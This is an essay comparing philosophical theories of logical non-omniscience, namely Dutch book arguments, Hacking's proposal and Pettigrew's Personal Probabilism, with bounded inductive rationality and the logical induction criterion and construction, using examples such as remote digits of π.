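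The person with credence 1/10 that the quadrillionth digit is 7 will buy the earlier bet for 9 cents or sell it for 11. One of these trades is a Dutch book, but only a bookie who knows the digit can tell which. If a bookie who doesn't know the digit tosses a coin and happens to pick the right side, the person loses money in every logically possible world, but Hacking's test still doesn't count her as irrational.

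The standard Dutch book argument for probabilism requires only that bets guaranteeing the agent a loss exist, while Hacking's version requires the bookie to know of them. Neither version limits how long the bookie may take to find them.

### How hard it is to check for coherence

Checking three sentences takes a moment, but checking a long list may take far too long, even if the sentences use only "and", "or" and "not".

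Suppose someone is certain of these four sentences: "A or B", "A or not-B", "not-A or B" and "not-A or not-B". Each of the four combinations of truth values for A and B makes exactly one of the sentences false. For 99 cents each, a bookie can sell her four bets, one on each sentence, that pay $1 if the sentence is true. The bookie collects $3.96 and always pays out $3.

A person can coherently be certain of every sentence on a list only if some world makes them all true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Any method for checking coherence would also solve this problem, so checking coherence is at least as hard.

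The problem of deciding whether given credences are coherent is also in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By a standard theorem of geometry, coherent credences in m sentences are always a weighted average of the truth values at no more than m + 1 worlds, so a list of those worlds and their weights is such a proof. For credence 7/15 in each of A, B and "A or B", the list needs only two worlds, one where all three sentences are true, with weight 7/15, and one where all three are false, with weight 8/15. Since the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, it is NP-complete.

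There may be no similar short proof of *incoherence*. A Dutch book is the obvious candidate, but checking one means confirming that the agent loses at every world, and 100 logically independent sentences give about 10³⁰ worlds. Often there is a shortcut, like the entailment from A to C, but nobody knows a method that always provides one. So a bookie could have a Dutch book and be unable to tell that it guarantees him a profit.

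Computers can search for Dutch books by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that linear programming can also compute degrees of incoherence. Linear programs are easy to solve relative to their size, but the obvious program for this problem has a constraint for every world.

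How much weight a philosopher can put on the difficulty of checking coherence and finding Dutch books depends on whether P = NP, which is still an open question. If P = NP, there is a polynomial-time method for checking coherence and for finding a Dutch book whenever one exists. If P ≠ NP, no such method works for every list of sentences.

NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases among lists of every length, so it doesn't show that any particular person would have trouble checking her own credences.

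### Limiting the bookie's computing power

A natural proposal is that a person is irrational only if a bookie with limited computing power could exploit her. Most work on this idea comes from outside philosophy. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* discusses which Dutch book arguments still apply to someone uncertain about logic. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes bounded Dutch books as a definition of understanding in language models and as a goal for training them.

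*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* defends a position it places between ideal epistemology and bounded rationality. It aims to escape Carr's criticisms of bounded theories while keeping many of the virtues Thorstad claims for them. But requiring a bookie's methods to be computable would not protect someone unsure of a digit of π from a Dutch book, because every digit of π is computable.

Limiting the bookie's time doesn't protect the agent either if the only question is about one digit. If the digit is 7, a program that prints "7" is correct and runs almost instantly. We could exclude this program by requiring the bookie to know that its answer is right, but then the limit on the bookie's knowledge, rather than time, would protect the agent. The time limit matters when there is a long sequence of questions, because a fixed program can store only finitely many answers and has to calculate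 or guess the rest.

### Learning from a sequence of bets

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory for such sequences. In each round, an agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. She never learns what the other options would have yielded, and the theory doesn't assume there is any fact about this. She tries to get the highest reward in the current round, whatever the effect on later ones.

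In each round she also estimates the reward she will get. The theory compares her with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The set might contain every hypothesis computable within some time limit. She is a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions.

1. **She does not overestimate.** Her average estimate does not exceed her average reward in the long run.
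2. **She covers every hypothesis.** If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must have tested it by choosing what it recommends, and it must have failed. To judge this, add up the reward minus the promise over all the rounds in which she tested it. As she keeps rejecting the hypothesis, this total has to fall without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with digits of π. In round t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit (0 or 1), and the other pays a known amount. Suppose this amount alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance.

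One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. Its total therefore stays at 0, and she can reject it only finitely often, so her estimates must eventually be at least 0.4 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit averages 0.5 when she tests this hypothesis, so its total rises and she can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.5. In the long run, then, her estimates average at least 0.55, halfway between 0.5 and 0.6. Since she does not overestimate, her rewards also average at least 0.55. She can achieve this only by choosing the digit in nearly every round where the known amount is 0.4, and the known amount in nearly every round where it is 0.6.

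Real agents can meet the conditions. In the proof, the hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The highest bidder pays what it promised and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can bid again later. Running this auction takes slightly more computing time than running the hypotheses. Another theorem shows that, under mild assumptions, an agent with the same time limit as the hypotheses cannot meet the conditions.

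The main result about exploitation is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option in each round that guarantees some amount, and can efficiently compute that amount, her long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. Suppose that in every round a bookie offers her bets like those on A and C, which she can decline. Declining guarantees that she loses nothing, while accepting costs her at least 10 cents, so the proportion of rounds in which she accepts must shrink towards zero. Because the result only concerns averages, her total losses may still grow forever, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

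The result also holds when a bookie can predict the agent. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if her program would choose the first option and 0 if it wouldn't. An agent who knew all logical facts would know her own choice and see that the other option was better, so she couldn't consistently choose the best option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that the second option pays 0 whenever she takes it, and almost always takes the 0.5.

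This theory answers Eells better than Hacking's test does. The hypotheses set the standard, and one of them may recommend declining the bets, so a person can't excuse a mistake indefinitely by failing to notice it. But the theory permits any mistakes over a finite number of rounds, so it gives no guidance to the person with a single bet on the quadrillionth digit. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, and think no theory could guide people in practice on what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture.

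If she bet on many remote decimal digits and could not predict them better than chance, she would have to learn to stop paying 50 cents for a $1 bet that a digit is 7, and to choose that bet over an alternative worth less than 10 cents. This gives a credence of 1/10 some support that Personal Probabilism does not, but only as a policy for many digits.

The theory is also about choices and estimated rewards, so it doesn't directly require credences in A, B and C to be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could yield the kind of coherence that *Logical Induction* (2016) obtains by considering only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm can construct.

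## Logical induction

Logical induction is an older theory of the same kind as Oesterheld and colleagues', but it is about credences rather than choices. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and presented it in their paper *Logical Induction* (2016, revised 2020). They wanted a principled way to assign probabilities to logical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, partly to help AI researchers design systems that reason reliably about computer programs and about themselves. They limit how much computing a bookie may do, whereas Hacking limited what a bookie may know.

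### A market in logical sentences

The theory treats credences as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the current price. If a share in "the quadrillionth digit of π is 7" costs 10 cents, the credence in that sentence is 0.1. A market is an algorithm that each day sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language.

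A deductive process proves theorems, adding a finite number each day to those it has already proved. By day n, for example, it might have proved every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Theorems are supposed to have high prices long before the process proves them.

A trader is an algorithm that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n is polynomial in n. A trader's orders can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't switch it from buying to selling. A trader doesn't have to estimate whether a sentence is true. For example, one simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive.

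The theory uses worlds to value shares in sentences that the process hasn't settled. A world assigns a truth value to every sentence. It must respect "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of propositional logic, and make everything proved so far true, but it may break the laws of logic in other ways. So some worlds have the wrong quadrillionth digit until the process has proved enough about it.

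These worlds also allow the market to price sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a proof appeared, the market would merely predict what is provable. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

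### The criterion

Let s_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that a trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales, and let P_i(φ) be the price that day. At a world w, where φ has the truth value w(φ), the trader's total by day n is

total(n, w) = Σ_{i ≤ n} Σ_φ s_i(φ) · (w(φ) − P_i(φ))

The trader exploits the market if these totals have a lower bound but no upper bound across all days n and all worlds consistent with what the process has proved by day n. This means that the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

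Suppose the quadrillionth digit is 7, the process proves this on day 1,000, and the market still prices the sentence at 10 cents forever. A trader buys one share every day.

| Day | Shares held | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$0.10 | +$0.90 |
| 999 | 999 | −$99.90 | +$899.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | +$900 | +$900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | +$9,000 | +$9,000 |

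The trader never risks more than $99.90, and its gains grow without limit, so the market is not a logical inductor. If the digit were 3, this trader would lose 10 cents a day, but a trader that sold a share every day would exploit the market. A market fails the criterion if any efficient trader exploits it, whether or not anyone could have picked out that trader in advance. The market can avoid exploitation by either trader if its price moves towards $1 or $0 after the proof arrives.

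The criterion is in most respects weaker than a ban on Dutch books, since it covers only efficient traders and allows the market any finite loss. It is stricter in one respect, because a Dutch book has to make money at every world, whereas a trader can exploit the market with unlimited gains at only some worlds, as long as its losses at the others are limited.

### How to build a logical inductor

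*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader and then sets prices at which the large trader cannot make money.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a computer program and a time limit that grows as a power of n. If a program produces a valid set of orders within its limit, the algorithm uses them. If not, that trader does nothing for the day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
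2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a version of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars at any world still open. It scales down any order that could take the loss past b.
3. **Combine them.** The large trader adds up the orders of all these versions, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The kth trader joins on day k, so each day's orders are finite. With these weights, the large trader can never lose more than $2.
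4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the large trader's orders that day would gain it almost nothing at any world.

The fourth step looks circular, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices depend on the orders. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem resolves this. Take any list of prices for the sentences that the large trader might trade that day, and adjust each one as follows:

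new price = old price + number of shares the large trader would buy at the old prices

A result above 1 becomes 1, and a result below 0 becomes 0. The possible price lists form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The adjustment moves points continuously within this cube, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point where it was.

At that point the large trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't make money on either kind of trade. For example, if the trader would buy 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the only fixed price is 70 cents, where it doesn't trade. If it would buy one share at any price, the fixed price is $1, where it buys but can't gain.

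The exact fixed point may not consist of fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The large trader therefore gains less than $1 in total.

So no efficient trader exploits the market. If one did, some version of it would have a large enough budget to make all the same trades. This version has a fixed weight in the large trader, and the other members can lose at most $2 between them. The large trader's gains would then also be unlimited, but they never reach $1.

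Traders have to respond continuously to prices because of sentences like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, it would make money whatever the price was. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

### Convergence and coherence

The theorems in *Logical Induction* hold for every logical inductor, not just the one this algorithm produces. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property being proved.

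Every sentence's price converges to a limit. If a sentence's price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never own more than one share.

The limits obey the axioms of probability, and they are 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. For example, if a market kept A at 50 cents and "A or B" at 40 cents, a trader could sell A and buy "A or B" every day, as the bookie did in the earlier bets, and gain at least 10 cents each time.

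If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price instead fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would keep gaining shares. All of them could still pay out, because the deductive process never refutes the sentence. A trader can thus exploit the market without ever having a guaranteed profit.

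In 2012, Abram Demski had already published an algorithm that achieves coherence in the limit. The more distinctive results about logical induction concern how early the prices become reasonable.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

If an efficient program lists theorems, one a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

*Logical Induction* gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this. For each particular input, they do prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, since one can run the program and check. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. The program may not finish running on input n until long after day n, but a trader can buy a share whenever the nth sentence costs less than, say, 95 cents on day n, wait for the proof, make at least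 5 cents and start again. If the market underpriced such sentences infinitely often, the trader would exploit it while never having more than one share at risk. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

Prices also come to reflect relations among sentences whose truth values remain unknown. For each input, exactly one of the claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true. The sum of their prices on day n therefore tends to $1, even if no trader can determine which is true. The same holds for any finite set of alternatives that an efficient program can list, including the ten answers about a digit of π.

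### Distant digits of π

The theorem about lists of theorems doesn't determine the price of a claim about a distant digit. Sentences of the form "the digit at position n is 7" are easy to list for successive values of n, but some are false, and there may be no efficient way to leave those out.

*Logical Induction* calls a series of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a proportion p of them are true, and the proportion is still p among those that any efficient rule selects. The rule may use the market's own prices and may give some sentences more weight than others. The paper also proves that the price of the nth sentence in such a series on day n tends to p.

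The digits have to be very far out for the theorem to apply, because a rule for picking out positions could use whatever the pricing algorithm has worked out, and that algorithm is much slower than any of the traders. The nth sentence in the paper's example is therefore about the digit at position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function. In its usual form, this function gives positions 3, 7 and 61, and then a number far too long to write out. If no efficient rule can pick out positions where 7 is more or less common than one time in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits are unpredictable in this way.

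Suppose the market priced these sentences at 6 cents instead. A trader that bought 1,000 shares over time would spend $60, and about 100 of them would pay out, for a profit of about $40. At a price of 50 cents, a trader could sell 1,000 shares for $500 and pay out about $100. Either trader can limit its risk by waiting for the process to settle each digit before betting on the next. The waits are enormous for digits at such remote positions, but the criterion doesn't limit how long they can be.

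The right price can still look badly wrong for long periods. In another series from the paper, the first sentence is about whether a distant digit is even, the next 10 are all about a second digit, the next 100 about a third, the next 1,000 about a fourth, and so on. If the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true. A later run of false sentences can pull the proportion back down, so it may never settle. But a price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence considered alone. A stronger version of the theorem yields this price because its test uses only rules that put limited weight on sentences whose predecessors are still unsettled. A run of 1,000 copies therefore can't count as 1,000 separate results.

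### Prices for later prices

A market is an algorithm, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, and the market has to price those sentences too. For example, it prices the claim that a certain sentence will cost more than 30 cents on some later day, and the same claim for 40 cents and other thresholds. The average of these prices over evenly spaced thresholds is the market's expectation of the later price.

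For any series that an efficient program can write out, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches this expectation. In the series about π, the process will eventually settle each digit, and the price will go to $1 or $0. Weighting these outcomes by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 10 cents, which is what the price should already be. The result resembles the reflection principle that Staffel and De Bona use, except that it holds only approximately and in the long run.

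A related theorem deals with trust in later prices. Roughly, the price of a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, should be at least 95 cents, even if its current price is low. This can't hold exactly for every sentence. For example, "My price on day 1,000 will be below 50 cents" is certainly false if its price that day is 50 cents or more. The theorem avoids the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one.

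Self-referring sentences have stable prices. If the nth sentence in a series is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the price on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 80 cents and by selling if it were clearly above.

### What the guarantees leave open

All these theorems are about the long run. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can gain more than a finite amount from the change. *Logical Induction* gives the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. A market can also price A at 50 cents and "A or B" at 40 cents for a million days and still meet the criterion, provided it corrects these prices afterwards.

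The same goes for the person considering the quadrillionth digit of π. A market could price the answer 7 at 50 cents every day until the deductive process settles the question, and its prices could be faultless from then on. The frequency theorem supports 10 cents only as the eventual price for an endless series of such questions.

There is also no general way to compute how long a theorem's price takes to settle near $1. Suppose an algorithm could take any sentence and any margin and return a deadline, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day after its deadline when the price is outside that margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If not, its price has a limit below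 $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no algorithm can decide what is provable in a theory that can describe computations, so no algorithm can compute these deadlines.

Computable prices also cannot be perfectly coherent on any given day. Suppose one day's prices obeyed the probability axioms and gave every theorem of arithmetic a price of $1. We could go through all sentences in order, accepting each one if its conjunction with everything accepted so far had a price above zero, and otherwise accepting its negation. This algorithm would decide every sentence in the language of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms of arithmetic, which Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

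Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study the same obstacle in inductive logic, which uses probabilities of sentences to analyse scientific reasoning. They show that if all truths of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If certainty is required only for what is provable, a formula can define them but no algorithm can compute them. A logical inductor avoids this result because its prices, which are computable each day, are coherent only in the limit.

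A logical inductor can also fail to become certain of a general claim, even in the limit, when every case it checks is true. Many people would want it to become certain, and it seems that it should. For a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic and any computable function f, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 as n grows. But the price of the claim that the axioms are consistent stays below $1 even in the limit, because the axioms don't prove it. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can always become certain in such cases while also having open-mindedness about unsettled sentences and even a weak form of coherence in the limit.

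The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches blindly through lists of fractions, and its running time depends on the order in which it tries them. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the running time "abysmal" and say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No algorithm can implement that theory exactly, but it inspired methods that people use.

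### Criticism and later work

Some objections concern what the criterion rewards, so a faster algorithm would not remove them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a project to estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof. By default, that project treats two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them. Its estimates are supposed to follow from the arguments, while a logical inductor's prices depend on which methods have done well so far.

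The 10-cent price for the digit of π comes from the success of traders who bet on earlier digits, so it doesn't reflect any reason specific to this digit. Nor does the criterion directly determine how much a mathematician should raise her credence in a conjecture when she finds a good but incomplete argument for it. It guarantees only that if such arguments form a pattern that an efficient trader can profit from, prices will eventually reflect it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its prices is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account may be possible.

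The limit on computing time is also somewhat arbitrary. The construction works equally well with traders limited to, say, n² steps on day n, and the resulting market would run faster but detect fewer patterns. Someone who takes the criterion as an account of rationality has to explain why one particular limit is correct. "Logical Induction" claims only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logic.

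"Logical Induction" lists several problems it leaves open. A logical inductor doesn't decide which questions to think about, so nobody can direct it to work on one conjecture. It may have sensible prices for what would follow if a theorem were false, but no result guarantees this, since the theorem's negation ends up with a price of 0. It gets better at finding patterns in old data, but it does so by trying every efficient method in turn. That is at best a weak answer to the problem of old evidence, because it doesn't explain how a scientist like Einstein comes up with a new theory.

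Researchers have continued to use the theory, mostly outside philosophy. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it in work on prediction. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it to mathematicians as one answer to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. In his example, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A program with limited resources for finding proofs may not find one in time, and then it has no other basis for its choice. Levine suggests that a logical inductor's price for "the other program will cooperate" could give the program a degree of confidence when it has no proof.

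## Whether the philosophical work and logical induction meet and agree

Logical induction and the philosophical theories of logical ignorance share early sources. Elga and Rayo name two 1967 papers, by Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking, as important early discussions of the problems that certainty about logic creates for decision theory. *Logical Induction* cites both papers. Citations suggest that the researchers who developed logical induction have since engaged more with the philosophical work than philosophers have with logical induction.

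### Who cites whom

*Logical Induction* begins with a list of properties that good reasoning about logic should have, and credits many of them to philosophers and statisticians. It traces approximate coherence to I. J. Good in 1950, a credence of about 10% in each possible value of a remote digit of π to Savage, and the requirement that people know what they know to Jaakko Hintikka. It also cites Gaifman, Glymour and Eells, as well as Garber's 1983 paper. The title of the shorter paper by Garrabrant and colleagues includes the philosophers' name for the problem, "logical non-omniscience".

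*Logical Induction* also criticises Hacking. In his method, the rule that credence can't fall from a claim to its consequence applies only once someone has proved that it is a consequence. The paper objects that this doesn't settle what credences to have before the proof, when people may suspect a connection they can't prove. The same objection applies to Personal Probabilism, which Pettigrew published four years later.

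Pettigrew doesn't answer the objection. Pettigrew, Skipper and Bjerring, and Staffel and De Bona cite no work on logical induction, and neither do Dogramaci's two 2018 papers on logical ignorance. Elga and Rayo list ten works on probabilistic versions of the problem, some from outside philosophy, such as the economist Barton Lipman's, but none on logical induction. Dogramaci wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to develop Hacking's proposal or had even endorsed it in print. *Logical Induction*, which had appeared two years earlier, doesn't endorse the proposal but treats it as a serious attempt worth improving on.

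Logical induction partly fits what Schwarz asks for in his 2026 post, though he doesn't mention it. He wants a model that doesn't assume people have instant access to all their information and that, ideally, doesn't describe how their minds work. The logical induction criterion applies to any algorithm that sets prices, however it works inside. But the criterion permits any failure that doesn't last forever, so it wouldn't explain why people can combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, which is the pattern that interests Schwarz.

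In November 2025, PhilArchive listed 16 works that cite Pettigrew. Logical induction does not appear in any of their titles or in the abstracts displayed there. One of them, *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2024), by Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti, gives a Bayesian account of how an analogy with a more familiar area of mathematics can support a conjecture. *Logical Induction* opens with a similar question about how much Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes should have raised people's credence in the twin prime conjecture.

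A missing citation shows that a paper doesn't build on a theory, but not that its author has rejected the theory or never heard of it. Philosophers outside this small group may also have written about logical induction. Someone might know the theory and leave it out because philosophers usually ask what one person should think on one occasion, while most of the theorems about logical induction concern infinite sequences of questions.

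### The same cases under both theories

Personal Probabilism applies to a person's credences at one time, while the logical induction criterion applies to a whole history of prices. The table shows what each implies about five cases.

| Case | Personal Probabilism | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.5 in A and 0.4 in "A or B" for a million days, after ruling out worlds where A is true and "A or B" is false | forbidden | permitted |
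| The same credences forever | forbidden | forbidden |
| Credence 1/2 that the quadrillionth digit of π is 7, until a calculation settles it | permitted | permitted |
| Credence 1/2 in the answer 7 for every digit in an endless series of ever more remote ones | permitted | forbidden, if no efficient rule can predict the digits |
| Credence 1/2 forever in an instance of the law of excluded middle, because of doubts about classical logic | permitted | forbidden |

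### Which worlds count

Both theories use worlds that nobody has yet ruled out. In logical induction, these worlds determine what a trader's shares could still be worth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that once the deductive process has proved that P and Q are not both true, one share of each is worth at most $1 in total, even if nobody knows which sentence is false. If Pettigrew's agent learns this, she rules out the worlds where both are true, so her credences in P and Q can't sum to more than 1.

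The worlds of logical induction have to respect "and", "or" and "not", whereas Pettigrew's don't. Logical induction still avoids the objection Eells made to Garber, whose theory requires immediate certainty in tautologies too complex for anyone to recognise. In logical induction, the worlds only determine what shares are worth, so the price of a complicated tautology can be wrong on any given day.

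The theories do conflict about people who doubt classical logic. Pettigrew thinks his framework can represent someone who doesn't know whether the correct logic is classical logic or the logic of paradox, in which a sentence can be both true and false, and who may not know everything that follows in either. A logical inductor can price sentences about what follows in each logic, but it can't remain undecided between the two. "L or not-L" is true at all of the inductor's worlds, so the price of that sentence tends to $1. Williams's listener, who has credence 0.5 in it because he finds two solutions to the liar paradox equally plausible, would eventually have to give up his doubt.

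Neither theory explains how reasoning rules worlds out. Pettigrew sets this aside as part of what Jonathan Weisberg calls the "input problem", and suggests he could adopt Skipper and Bjerring's model of reasoning in steps. Logical induction also takes the proofs as given, since it works with any deductive process. That process proves only theorems, however, while Pettigrew's agent can mistakenly rule out the true answer.

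### Coherence now or eventually

*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that any computable beliefs about logic must leave something out, and asks what makes reasoning about mathematics good if not immunity to bad bets. Pettigrew's theory and logical induction both keep a weaker form of that immunity. Pettigrew requires it at every moment, but only against bets that lose in every world the person has not ruled out. Logical induction requires it only over time, and only against strategies that an efficient algorithm can follow.

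The two standards differ in strictness but are compatible, because a single reasoner can meet both. To find each day's prices, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* uses an adjustment that adds the large trader's orders to a list of prices, then raises any negative result to $0 and lowers any result above $1 to $1. We can change the last step as follows.

1. Take all the weighted averages of the truth values at the worlds still open. They form a convex region, and Personal Probabilism requires credences to lie inside it.
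2. After adding the orders to the prices, move the result to the nearest point of this region.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices in the region unchanged.
4. At those prices, the direction of the orders forms at least a right angle with the direction to every open world. The large trader therefore can't gain at any of these worlds.

As before, the algorithm can search for fractions that come close enough to such a point, and the rest of the construction works the same way. The result is a logical inductor that also satisfies Personal Probabilism every day, for the sentences it considers that day and the worlds its deductive process has left open. Gödel's and Rosser's theorems don't prevent this, because the prices only have to be consistent with what the process has proved so far. But Eells's objection applies again, because this reasoner has to be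 certain of every tautology she considers.

### Updating when nothing new is proved

Under superconditionalization, credences change only when a person rules out worlds. A logical inductor's prices can change even on a day when the deductive process proves nothing, for instance because new traders have joined the market.

Suppose a price rises from 10 cents to 30 cents on such a day. Pettigrew's argument implies that a person who planned this change would be open to a Dutch book, because a bookie could buy a share from her for 10 cents and sell it back the next day for 30. A trader would do the same if it could predict such rises efficiently, so a logical inductor can't make predictable changes of this kind forever, though it can make unpredictable ones.

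Whether these unpredictable changes break Pettigrew's rule depends on what counts as learning. He allows any mental activity to rule out worlds. A reasoner who runs a program finds out its output and can rule out the worlds where the output is different, so on this view the price moved because she learned something. In logical induction, by contrast, only theorems from the deductive process rule out worlds, while all other computation just moves prices.

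In deriving superconditionalization, Staffel and De Bona assume that a person's present credences are an average of those she might have later, and that she will be certain of whatever she learns. Logical inductors satisfy a version of the first assumption, approximately and in the long run. They needn't satisfy the second, because a computation can change a price without making anything certain.

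This matters when the reasoner makes mistakes. If a person wrongly rules out a true answer, superconditionalization can't restore it, whereas a price in logical induction that has only fallen can rise again. Pettigrew's agent can recover from such a mistake only if she treats her own result as a fallible report, as she might treat a colleague's.

### What credence a remote digit deserves

*Logical Induction* says we should be suspicious of someone who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 9. But neither its criterion nor Personal Probabilism forbids that credence. Both let a person choose her own credence about a single remote digit.

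Pettigrew's norms and logical induction differ about an endless series of digits. Pettigrew's norms allow a person to learn the frequency of 7s but don't require it. Suppose she begins with credence 1/2 that each remote digit is 7. If her weights treat the digits as draws from a source with an unknown frequency of 7s, every frequency being equally likely, then after she learns 1,000 digits, 100 of them 7s, her credence that the next one is 7 will be 101/1,002, or about 0.10. If her weights treat the digits as independent, her credence will stay at 1/2 however many she sees. A logical inductor's credence can't stay at 1/2 forever if 7s keep appearing at that rate, because a trader could keep profiting by selling shares in 7 at 50 cents.

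The same reasoning applies to conjectures. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts*, says that most people will understandably have credence 0.5 in an unproved theorem. Neither theory gives 0.5 any special status. If 80% of an endless series of conjectures turned out true, and no efficient rule could pick out the true ones, a logical inductor's price for each new conjecture would approach 80 cents.

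Among the philosophers, Dogramaci comes closest to logical induction. He uses direct inference to support a credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit of π is a 2, but he has no rule for choosing which group of positions to take the frequency from. Logical induction doesn't rely on a single group. If 7s were more common at positions that are powers of ten, a trader could profit by betting on 7s at those positions alone, and the price of those bets would eventually have to rise. This is a better answer than any fixed choice of group, but it requires a long series of bets, and the 15 powers of ten within the known digits are far too few.

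Dogramaci also has a different idea of what a theory of rationality should look like. He expects many basic norms, some of them redundant, and thinks it a mistake to look for the kind of short, elegant list that suits mathematicians. *Logical Induction* derives all its results from one criterion, which concerns only the prices. If two people have exactly the same credences every day, one by following good rules of reasoning and the other by luck, then either both meet the criterion or neither does. Dogramaci, however, would call only the first person's credences rational.

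### Trusting a later self and doubting a present one

*Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors come to trust their later prices more than their current ones. This result and the work on higher-order evidence mostly concern different problems. A later price deserves more trust because more computation has gone into it. But the pilot who may have hypoxia, or the person whose coffee may contain Christensen's drug, has to consider that something has damaged her reasoning, and thinking for longer might only add errors. Logical induction assumes that the algorithm runs correctly, so it doesn't cover her case.

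Logical induction does handle methods that are merely unreliable. Suppose a fast program guesses one very remote digit of π each day and is right six times in ten, and no efficient rule can separate its good guesses from its bad ones. The price of "today's guess is right" will then tend to 60 cents. Bayes' rule and Schoenfield's argument gave the same number for a person with that record, but only after the person bracketed the steps of her calculation. The market needs no special instruction to bracket the program's steps, because they are not among the theorems the deductive process has proved.

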